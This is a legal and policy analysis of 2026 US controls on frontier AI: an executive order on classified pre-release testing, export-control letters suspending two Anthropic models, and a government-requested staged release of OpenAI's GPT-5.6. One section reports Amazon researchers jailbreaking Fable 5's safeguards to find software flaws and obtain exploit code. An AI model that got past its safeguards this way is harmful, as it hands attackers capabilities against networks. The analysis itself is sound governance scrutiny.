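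Reports of what Sacks achieved do not quite match the May draft. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing an unnamed source, credits him with the shorter 30-day period, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models. It also reports that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for the licensing clause. But that draft already had a voluntary framework and all of the licensing clause. If the source is right, Sacks must have won those points in earlier drafting, and only the 30-day period came after the cancelled ceremony. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that he dropped his opposition once he had these concessions.

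### From first enquiry to public release

To illustrate how long the process could delay a model, suppose a developer has nearly finished one that is good at hacking, and the agencies' test is ready. The 30 days come from the order, but the days for the government's answer and the public release are invented.

| Day | Step | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer asks whether its model is covered | None for the government's answer |
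| 20 | The NSA director designates the model | None |
| 25 | The developer gives the government access | Up to 30 days before the planned release to partners |
| 55 | Trusted partners receive the model | None on how long they have it before everyone else |
| 111 | The developer releases the model to the public | None |

The example gives partners the model 56 days before its public release on day 111. That is roughly the time between the start of Project Glasswing and the signing of the order, when Mythos Preview was still restricted. Anthropic said that no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. With the May draft's 90 days, partners would have received the hypothetical model on day 115 and the public on day 171.

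Latham & Watkins and Just Security point out that the 30-day period ends when partners get the model, although many news reports described it as a review before public release. Just Security adds that the developer and the government might agree to keep a model within a group of partners indefinitely. Nothing in the order prevents this, but a developer that wants to recover its training costs would normally have a strong reason to sell more widely.

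"Up to 30 days" is a ceiling, so a company could offer three days and still meet the framework's terms. Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Theo Bearman urges agencies to use the whole period, because outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow them. If the agencies haven't finished by day 55, the developer may go ahead. The text does not specify whether the government must then give up its access. It also does not specify what should happen if testers find the model dangerous. In May, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) cited sources who expected the draft to postpone that question, and the signed version postponed it too.

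The government has its own uses for the models it examines. Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), directing the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the memorandum also supports the order by directing officials to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI technology. A developer negotiating access would want to know whether the NSA may only test its model or may also use it to look for flaws in foreign networks. The order requires "appropriate" limits on use but lets the agencies decide what those limits are.

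### Reasons for leaving the terms open

The best reason to classify the test is that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026) concedes this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, while opposing the arrangement. Publishing the tasks would also spoil them as a measure, since developers could train models on the answers or to score just below the threshold.

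This justifies hiding the tasks and perhaps the exact pass mark, but not leaving the public without any description of the category. Officials could publish a sentence such as "a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help" without revealing how they test for it. The need for secrecy is an even weaker reason to leave "trusted partner" undefined, because a requirement that partners operate critical infrastructure and store the model securely would not help an attacker.

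The speed of change is a good argument against writing a number into an executive order. A fixed threshold is also hard to set. Nguyen observes that dangerous models escape evaluation if the definition is too narrow, and that the few people able to evaluate models run out of time if it is too broad. Agencies can adjust a threshold more easily than a president can reissue an order. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) interprets the instruction to "develop and maintain" the test as allowing for changes at the frontier. The need for updates explains why Trump delegated the definition, but it has little bearing on whether the agencies should publish the result, since they can also revise a published definition.

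Disagreement inside the administration probably explains more than either of these. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed, while Sacks wanted as little government involvement as possible. Ferren sees the order's delay as a sign that the administration has not decided whether to race China, take control of AI for military use or reduce the worst risks first. Officials who disagree about how many models the government should examine can still agree to let the NSA work it out within 60 days. The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from leaks, and leakers have their own motives. But the texts support it, because the two sides fought over the number of days while the definitions stayed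 just as vague.

The last reason is that the framework is voluntary. A criminal statute has to state what it forbids, but a company that joins a voluntary programme can ask what the terms are and leave if it dislikes them. This works reasonably well for large developers, which can afford lawyers and staff with security clearances, but not for organisations that want access to a model. A bank or software company that officials pass over has not volunteered for anything, and it may face attackers with comparable tools while its competitors use the new model to repair their systems. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) warns of a tiered system in which certain companies get preferential early access.

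### Critics and supporters

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is mainly concerned that the framework could cover too little. Major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might set narrow criteria, or the review might be too short to find the risks. CRS also could not tell what resources the agencies would have to build the test, because the order relies on existing appropriations.

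The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that works on science and security, worries more about concentrated power. It objects that the NSA director would both write the standard and judge models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the Defense Department and have secure facilities, assess the models, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function each organisation performs. The group admits that another layer of assessment would take time and money, and the review lasts only 30 days. The NIST proposal would not delay any particular model and seems easier to adopt.

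Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Outsiders would be unable to check whether the NSA had applied its threshold consistently. Members of Congress and auditors with clearances already examine other classified programmes, and they could oversee a secret test too, but Trump would have had to provide for it.

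Free-market critics fear favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware, which quoted him, noted that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute. Crews and Melugin raise a milder concern in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, which praises the rejection of licensing but expresses unease about officials identifying frontier models and selecting partners. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) also welcomes the voluntary approach, but warns of a de facto gatekeeping regime that could favour established companies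 or give future administrations too much leverage.

The administration denies any such intention. Its fact sheet says Trump is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". In a post reproduced in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, the White House science office also rejected the idea that it was overseeing all new models. Neither statement answers Londoño's complaint, which is about what officials could do with an undefined power, whatever they intend now. Published criteria for choosing partners would at least give a rejected organisation a basis for objecting.

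Much of the industry was content with the order. Politico's *Trump's AI order is a blow against laissez-faire* (2026) reports that several tech lobbyists are broadly happy with it as long as much stricter rules do not follow. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said he did not see it as a zero-sum game. The article also quotes a complaint that developers must engage with "a threshold they can't fully see", though the speaker expected most to accept this for national security reasons. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council thinks combining classified tests with voluntary access is far better than broad licensing. Just Security offers a less flattering explanation for the industry's reaction, which is that the leading companies would help write the rules on who gets early access and could use them to keep smaller rivals out.

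Frazier and Rozenshtein make the best case for accepting an imperfect order. They concede that a secret test and a government role in choosing partners give officials a way to favor some companies over others. But they expect the government to seek early access to powerful models anyway, and without a settled process it would do so through private calls, on terms that vary by company. Their argument for having a process is persuasive, but it would be stronger if the order had specified more of that process, since the text leaves the agencies free to negotiate separately with each developer. The agencies prepared a framework by August but did not publish it.

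## The export-control letters to Anthropic: named models and listed partners

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named two AI models in a letter to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, before the agencies had built the order's secret test. By that night, no customer could use either model. Lutnick used export law, which lets officials single out one company's product, so he did not have to show that the models had crossed a threshold. Two weeks later, he sent a second letter listing "trusted partners" who could use one of the models again.

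### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only selected organisations could use it. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, with extra safeguards to block hacking tasks.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff in California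 as well as its customers in Paris or Seoul.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

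Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Annex A of the letter lists these partners, more than 100 US institutions including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic could now serve those institutions and their foreign employees without a licence, and its own foreign employees could use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

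| Period | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Organisations that Anthropic selected | The public |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | Institutions in Annex A, and Anthropic's staff | No customers |
| From July 1 | Organisations that Anthropic selects, with no licence needed | The public, as Anthropic restored access |

All of these controls came after release. The officials who designed the order wanted to see a model before customers did, but Lutnick recalled one that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people already had.

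### What set off the first letter

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, jailbroke Fable 5, getting it to find software flaws despite its safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when this failed. A senior official cited in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to the warning.

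Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. According to Spencer Fane, Amazon's researchers also obtained code showing how to exploit flaws, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce the results. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

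Both sides accept that someone got past the safeguards, but they disagree about whether this gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic has the better public evidence on that point because it named other models that could do the same. The government published no evidence, though it may have had some it could not publish.

Officials also gave reasons that were hard to reconcile. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Semafor reported a further concern that Anthropic had shared Mythos with partners too closely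 linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Better safeguards would address Amazon's finding but would not secure a federal network or remove a partner, so Anthropic probably found it hard to work out what would get its models back.

Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards before the release. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment. If that is right, officials cleared Fable 5 and then recalled it within three days of its launch.

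It is less clear who did the government's own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, according to S&P Global (2026). But *The Once And Future Fable #5* (thezvi) quotes Dean Ball as saying that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the episode. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) mentions NSA reviewers among those who raised concerns, so the NSA may have supplied the analysis. Anthropic later trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the repaired safeguards before the controls ended and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

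Kessler also confirmed that the letter had gone through no interagency review, and said that none was necessary.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the Act, unlike earlier export statutes, has no expiry date. Commerce applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. An exporter normally checks a published list to see whether its product needs a licence for a given country.

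Someone who "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States makes what the regulations call a deemed export, even though nothing crosses a border. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Iranian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Iran.

Because the list cannot anticipate every danger, the regulations let the Bureau tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a transaction the list would allow. These "is-informed" letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and the government does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, often before it issues a public rule. In August 2022,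 for instance, Nvidia disclosed such a letter about its A100 and H100 chips, and the Bureau published general controls that October.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, in Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the Bureau require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to certain countries' military intelligence.

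A company that receives an is-informed letter can apply for a licence through an online portal. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications, but Kessler said that Commerce does not need the other departments' formal approval to send the letter, which imposes the licence requirement. Anthropic got its models back through later letters from Lutnick instead.

The first letter would have applied to different users as follows.

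| User | Licence needed under the June 12 letter? | Fit with ordinary export rules |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Not an export |
| US citizen on a trip to France | Apparently, since the letter covers every destination | An export only if answering a question sends "the model" abroad |
| Canadian programmer in Toronto | Yes | The same problem |
| Indian engineer on a work visa at a US bank | Yes | A deemed export only if using the model "releases" technology |
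| Foreign researcher at Anthropic who handles the model's weights | Yes | A deemed export, if the weights are controlled technology |

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Most of Fable 5's users were in the middle rows of that table. When a user abroad sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives text, Reddie says, they get access to a capability across the border without possessing the technology.

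Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things Commerce might claim to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, since customers never receive them. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, using a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so in June 2026 it had no published category of models it was willing to use.

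The Bureau's own record gives little support for controlling access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the Bureau's website when Lutnick wrote. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. The Bureau had lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and Congress had still not enacted it by November.

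Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also argues that chatting with Fable 5 is not a "release" of its technology. The Bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and a person who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory might obtain much of the technology through distillation, by training its own model on masses of Fable 5's answers. The Harvard essay's answer is an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An expert can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is expressly not a deemed export. The analogy works well for users inside the country but less well for users abroad, because sending object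 code out of the country is an ordinary export of software. Distillation is also a practical concern, since Anthropic had itself accused Alibaba of running almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for that purpose. Even so, a control aimed at distillation would limit mass querying and would not affect a lawyer in Toronto who asks a few questions a day.

Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could arguably control the models' answers instead. A working method for breaking into a network might count as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the regulations do list technology for developing "intrusion software". A user plainly receives an answer, so nobody would have to argue about whether the model "released" it. But Lutnick named the models, not any kind of answer, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify any item the models were supposedly necessary to develop, produce or use.

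The Bureau took a more conventional route in November 2026, when it restricted remote access to advanced chips in data centres. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule applies the licence requirement largely to physical chips, which the Bureau already controls, and sets a published limit on how much computing power a data centre may supply to Chinese companies. Even so, WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau has authority for all of it.

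### Military intelligence and everyone else

The Bureau of Industry and Security created Section 744.22 in January 2021, through its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, to keep US items away from the military intelligence services of a few countries. Its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025) names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and the section also covers countries such as Iran and North Korea. Lutnick used the section to require a licence for people outside those countries, including a nurse in Denmark.

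He could defend this as a precaution, since a Chinese intelligence officer would hide his identity and might well use an account in Denmark. But the section covers *specific* exports, and it is hard to see how that could include every export to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

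Section 4817 has no such list of countries, so it could support a worldwide control, but it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed that process. Kessler later testified that no interagency review was needed. That fairly describes is-informed letters in general, but it is a weaker defence of a letter that also relies on section 4817. Citing both provisions does not obviously make up for what each lacks.

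The regulations also exclude published software and technology, meaning material that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The Harvard essay considers this exclusion a plausible way out for Anthropic. It seems to me the weaker argument, because it works only against the theory that every answer releases the model's technology to the person who reads it. Anthropic had not published either model in the ordinary sense, since nobody could download Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was never open to the public. But if answers do release the technology, Anthropic had already released it to a vast number of people before the letter arrived, and Commerce would have to explain why this counted as an export but not as publication. Commerce could probably point to Anthropic's terms of use, which restrict what customers may do with the answers.

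### The government's best case

If the danger was real, a company had put a product on the market that could, with a trick, write attacks on networks the government had not yet repaired. Officials asked the company to stop, and it declined. A public rule would have taken months, while an is-informed letter took effect in an afternoon. Section 4817 mentions such letters by name, so Congress must have expected Commerce to act quickly and privately at times.

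The cloud opinions are also less damaging to the government's case than they look. The Bureau wrote them about ordinary business software and rented computing power, long before anyone could rent a service that finds unknown flaws and writes code to exploit them. An agency may change its position when the facts change, and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials' predictions about national security. The government could add that it kept the controls for only 18 days and lifted them once Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

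This is a reasonable case for doing something, but it is less convincing as a case for this particular letter, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. If a foreign intelligence service could get the same help from another American model, stopping Fable 5 did little to deny it that help. The government's position would be much stronger if it could show that the jailbreak had unlocked abilities that only Mythos 5 had.

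### What Congress delegated

The policy section of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2021), calls for using export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the economy, and only as far as national security or foreign policy makes them necessary. For emerging technologies, officials must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. When choosing how strict a control should be, the Secretary of Commerce must consider the countries already under restrictions and the likely uses and users.

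The export statute easily satisfies the intelligible-principle test. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund whose size the Federal Communications Commission largely determines. The Court asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and the export statute makes both clear. Courts also let Congress delegate more broadly in foreign affairs. One of the leading cases, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), concerned a ban on arms sales abroad.

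A challenger would have a stronger case arguing that Lutnick ignored Congress's directions than arguing that Congress gave too few. The requirement to consider whether a control would limit the technology's spread is especially difficult for him because of the point above about GPT-5.5.

The major questions doctrine gives a challenger a stronger argument. The power to switch off a leading AI model worldwide is plausibly a matter of vast economic significance. Commerce had never claimed that power, had told companies for years that remote access was outside its rules, and had asked Congress for new authority. In earlier cases, courts have treated each of these factors as a reason to doubt an agency's authority.

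But the major questions doctrine may not apply to national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the Court had never used it in that field. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held 6–3 that the president's emergency economic powers do not include tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine and rejected an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, but only two justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, and the dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

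Only three justices have therefore endorsed using the doctrine in the way a challenger would need. The cases also differ because the emergency statute does not mention tariffs, whereas the export statute expressly provides for licences, and the dispute is over what counts as an export. A judge could settle that by reading the definitions, and on an ordinary reading Commerce would probably lose on whether access by most foreign users is an export. The doctrine would matter mainly if the judge found the definitions ambiguous.

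### Claims that survive the APA exemption

A court may never reach these questions, because 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts functions under the export statute from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review. A company therefore cannot use the APA to argue that an is-informed letter is arbitrary, that it lacks evidence, or that Commerce should have taken public comments first. Under most other statutes, Anthropic could have sued under the APA as soon as Lutnick's letter arrived, because the letter was binding immediately and so was final under *Bennett v. Spear*.

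A company can still claim that an official acted *ultra vires*, or beyond his legal powers. This is much harder to win than an ordinary argument that he misread the statute, because the challenger must usually show that he plainly exceeded his authority and broke a specific prohibition. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a losing football team's long throw at the end of a game. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a case under the export statute, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's place on a trade blacklist because the company had not shown such a clear violation.

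Section 4817 itself contains the best candidate for a specific prohibition. Congress barred Commerce from using that section against anything exempt from the president's emergency economic powers, including "informational materials" such as publications and films. In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The Harvard essay treats the export regulations as lacking this limit, but section 4817 incorporates it by cross-reference. It is unclear whether the exemption protects an AI model's answers, which do not exist until someone asks for them. The exemption also excludes some export-controlled information.

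Constitutional claims also survive, because courts do not read a statute as excluding them unless Congress clearly says so. Anthropic could have argued that the letter restricted speech, or that the company lost valuable property without notice or a hearing, although the government has more freedom to act first in an emergency. It might also have claimed retaliation, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls and a judge later struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported.

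Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the export letter in Washington on June 23. Legion is a US company that builds software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises its claim that the directive exceeded the export statute. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Anthropic did not sue, and responded by thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. This is understandable, since the two were in daily talks.

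Legion dropped its claims soon after the controls ended (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge ruled on whether access is an export, so Commerce can make the same argument again.

### The partner list and validated end users

Lutnick had never required a licence for US citizens using Mythos 5 in the United States, so an American bank needed permission only for its foreign employees. But Anthropic had shut off access for everyone, and it restored the model only to organisations listed in Annex A, so US citizens at unlisted organisations still could not use it.

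Export law already had a way to approve trusted recipients. Since 2007, the validated end user programme has let certain foreign companies receive controlled US goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Under the regulations, officials consider factors such as a company's record of civilian use, its compliance with US export rules and its willingness to allow inspections. A committee from several departments decides which companies to approve, and the Bureau publishes their names and the items each may receive.

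| | Validated end users | Annex A |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any eligible company, by a published procedure | No published procedure |
| Criteria | In the regulations | None published |
| Who decides | A committee of several departments | The Commerce Secretary |
| Names | Published | Not published |
| Recipient's duties | Published, with reporting and inspections | Not published |
| Removal | By committee decision | "At any time" |

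The programme can cover AI, and in January 2025 the Biden administration rewrote its rules for data centres (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). A company with the broadest approval could build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The same rule set baseline security obligations (JD Supra, 2025). The Trump administration later abandoned the rule, but the rule's method of choosing recipients did not depend on the chip limits that critics disliked.

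Regulators can still withdraw approval granted under published criteria. In 2025 the Bureau withdrew the status of Samsung and SK Hynix chip plants in China, but it announced the decision publicly and gave the companies 120 days' notice, much more than Lutnick promised the institutions in Annex A.

The obvious defence of his list is that Commerce had two weeks, and hospitals or power companies that needed Mythos 5 to repair their systems would have objected to a lengthy application process. Anthropic described the recipients as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which is a sensible category. Commerce could have published that description as a criterion, with a short form for anyone the officials had missed. Foreign governments and companies that had used earlier versions of Mythos were even worse off, because the list included only US institutions and nobody told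 the others when they would get access.

### Effects on unreleased models

Lutnick acted after release, but other developers could draw a lesson from it about what to do before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order. Kessler was describing a voluntary process with a penalty for staying out, although the order itself disclaims any mandatory licensing.

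The June 30 letter tied the withdrawal of the controls to commitments Anthropic had made. The company had agreed to detect security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. It had also promised to give officials access to its frontier models before release and to provide computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Neither side has published the full terms of those commitments, and Lutnick set no procedure for deciding whether Anthropic had broken them.

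A developer has good reason to prefer a review before release to a recall afterward. Nobody has built a product on an unreleased model, so a 30-day delay before launch may well do less damage than an 18-day shutdown after it. Yet cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which had already let the government test Fable 5 and, if Reuters' source is right, had received its approval. A careful company would now want such approval in writing, from an official with the authority to bind the Commerce Department.

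The letters also give no help in working out which models are at risk. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objects that companies could not have foreseen the action and that the government did not treat similar models alike. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could address this under existing law by identifying the technical features that worry it and publishing a temporary entry on the control list, in a category meant for new technologies. Every developer could then check its models against the entry. The Bureau would still have to decide whether using a hosted model is an export, but it would have to do so publicly.

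## The staged release of GPT-5.6: a government request without an order

OpenAI had planned a public launch for GPT-5.6, its new family of models. At the White House's request, OpenAI instead released the models to about 20 companies on June 26, 2026, two weeks after Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. The public got access on July 9. No official issued an order or publicly cited a statute, so the legal position depends on how much choice a company has when the government only asks.

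### The request and the limited preview

OpenAI had been showing officials the models for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. The request to limit the launch came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, two White House offices that coordinate policy but do not license products. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

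Altman told his staff about the limited preview on June 24. In a memo the next day, which The Information quoted, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Lutnick had also phoned Altman after OpenAI told senior officials about its plan for a limited release, and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

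OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says the company was starting, at the government's request, with a few trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It adds that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman was blunter on social media, calling the change "bad news". In a post quoted by TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, he wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

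CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, citing a source who had spoken on July 7. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the approval. But according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders, so the company evidently thought it needed one.

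Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent. He did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review fixed something dangerous.

### Who chose the partners, and by what test

OpenAI executives said they sent officials a list of proposed customers and got feedback on it, but could not explain how the White House approved anyone, WIRED reported in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI's public statement that it had "shared" the partners' participation could also mean that it only kept officials informed. Altman's memo and the executives' briefing both describe approval, and they are probably closer to what happened.

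OpenAI did not name the partners, and neither the company nor the government has said whether officials rejected anyone or which office made the final decision.

There was no official test for the model either. The agencies had until August to build the classified test required by Executive Order 14409, so nobody could yet have designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model. "Mythos-like" is only a comparison with another company's product, and OpenAI's results partly support it. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, the strongest version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack without assembling a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated the model below the "Critical" level in its safety framework.

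The preview also restricted two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, which is harder to explain. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Both models improved at hacking tasks when they had more time to reason, so officials may have had a reason to include them, but they did not give one publicly.

Neither OpenAI nor the government has published a written request, a partner list or an approval. Anthropic, by contrast, received letters that cited legal provisions and listed the permitted institutions. OpenAI was treated more leniently but has less written evidence to use in court, and a company left off the partner list has none.

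### Whether the request was voluntary

No law would have punished OpenAI for refusing, so the request was voluntary in the White House official's sense. Critics use the word differently, asking whether a company could have withstood the consequences of refusing.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that OpenAI could not have refused the government's request. He thinks OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic, and he calls the export controls an implicit threat against all future frontier models. OpenAI also had no formal rule to rely on. A company that declines to join a programme with written terms can at least point to them and say it broke none.

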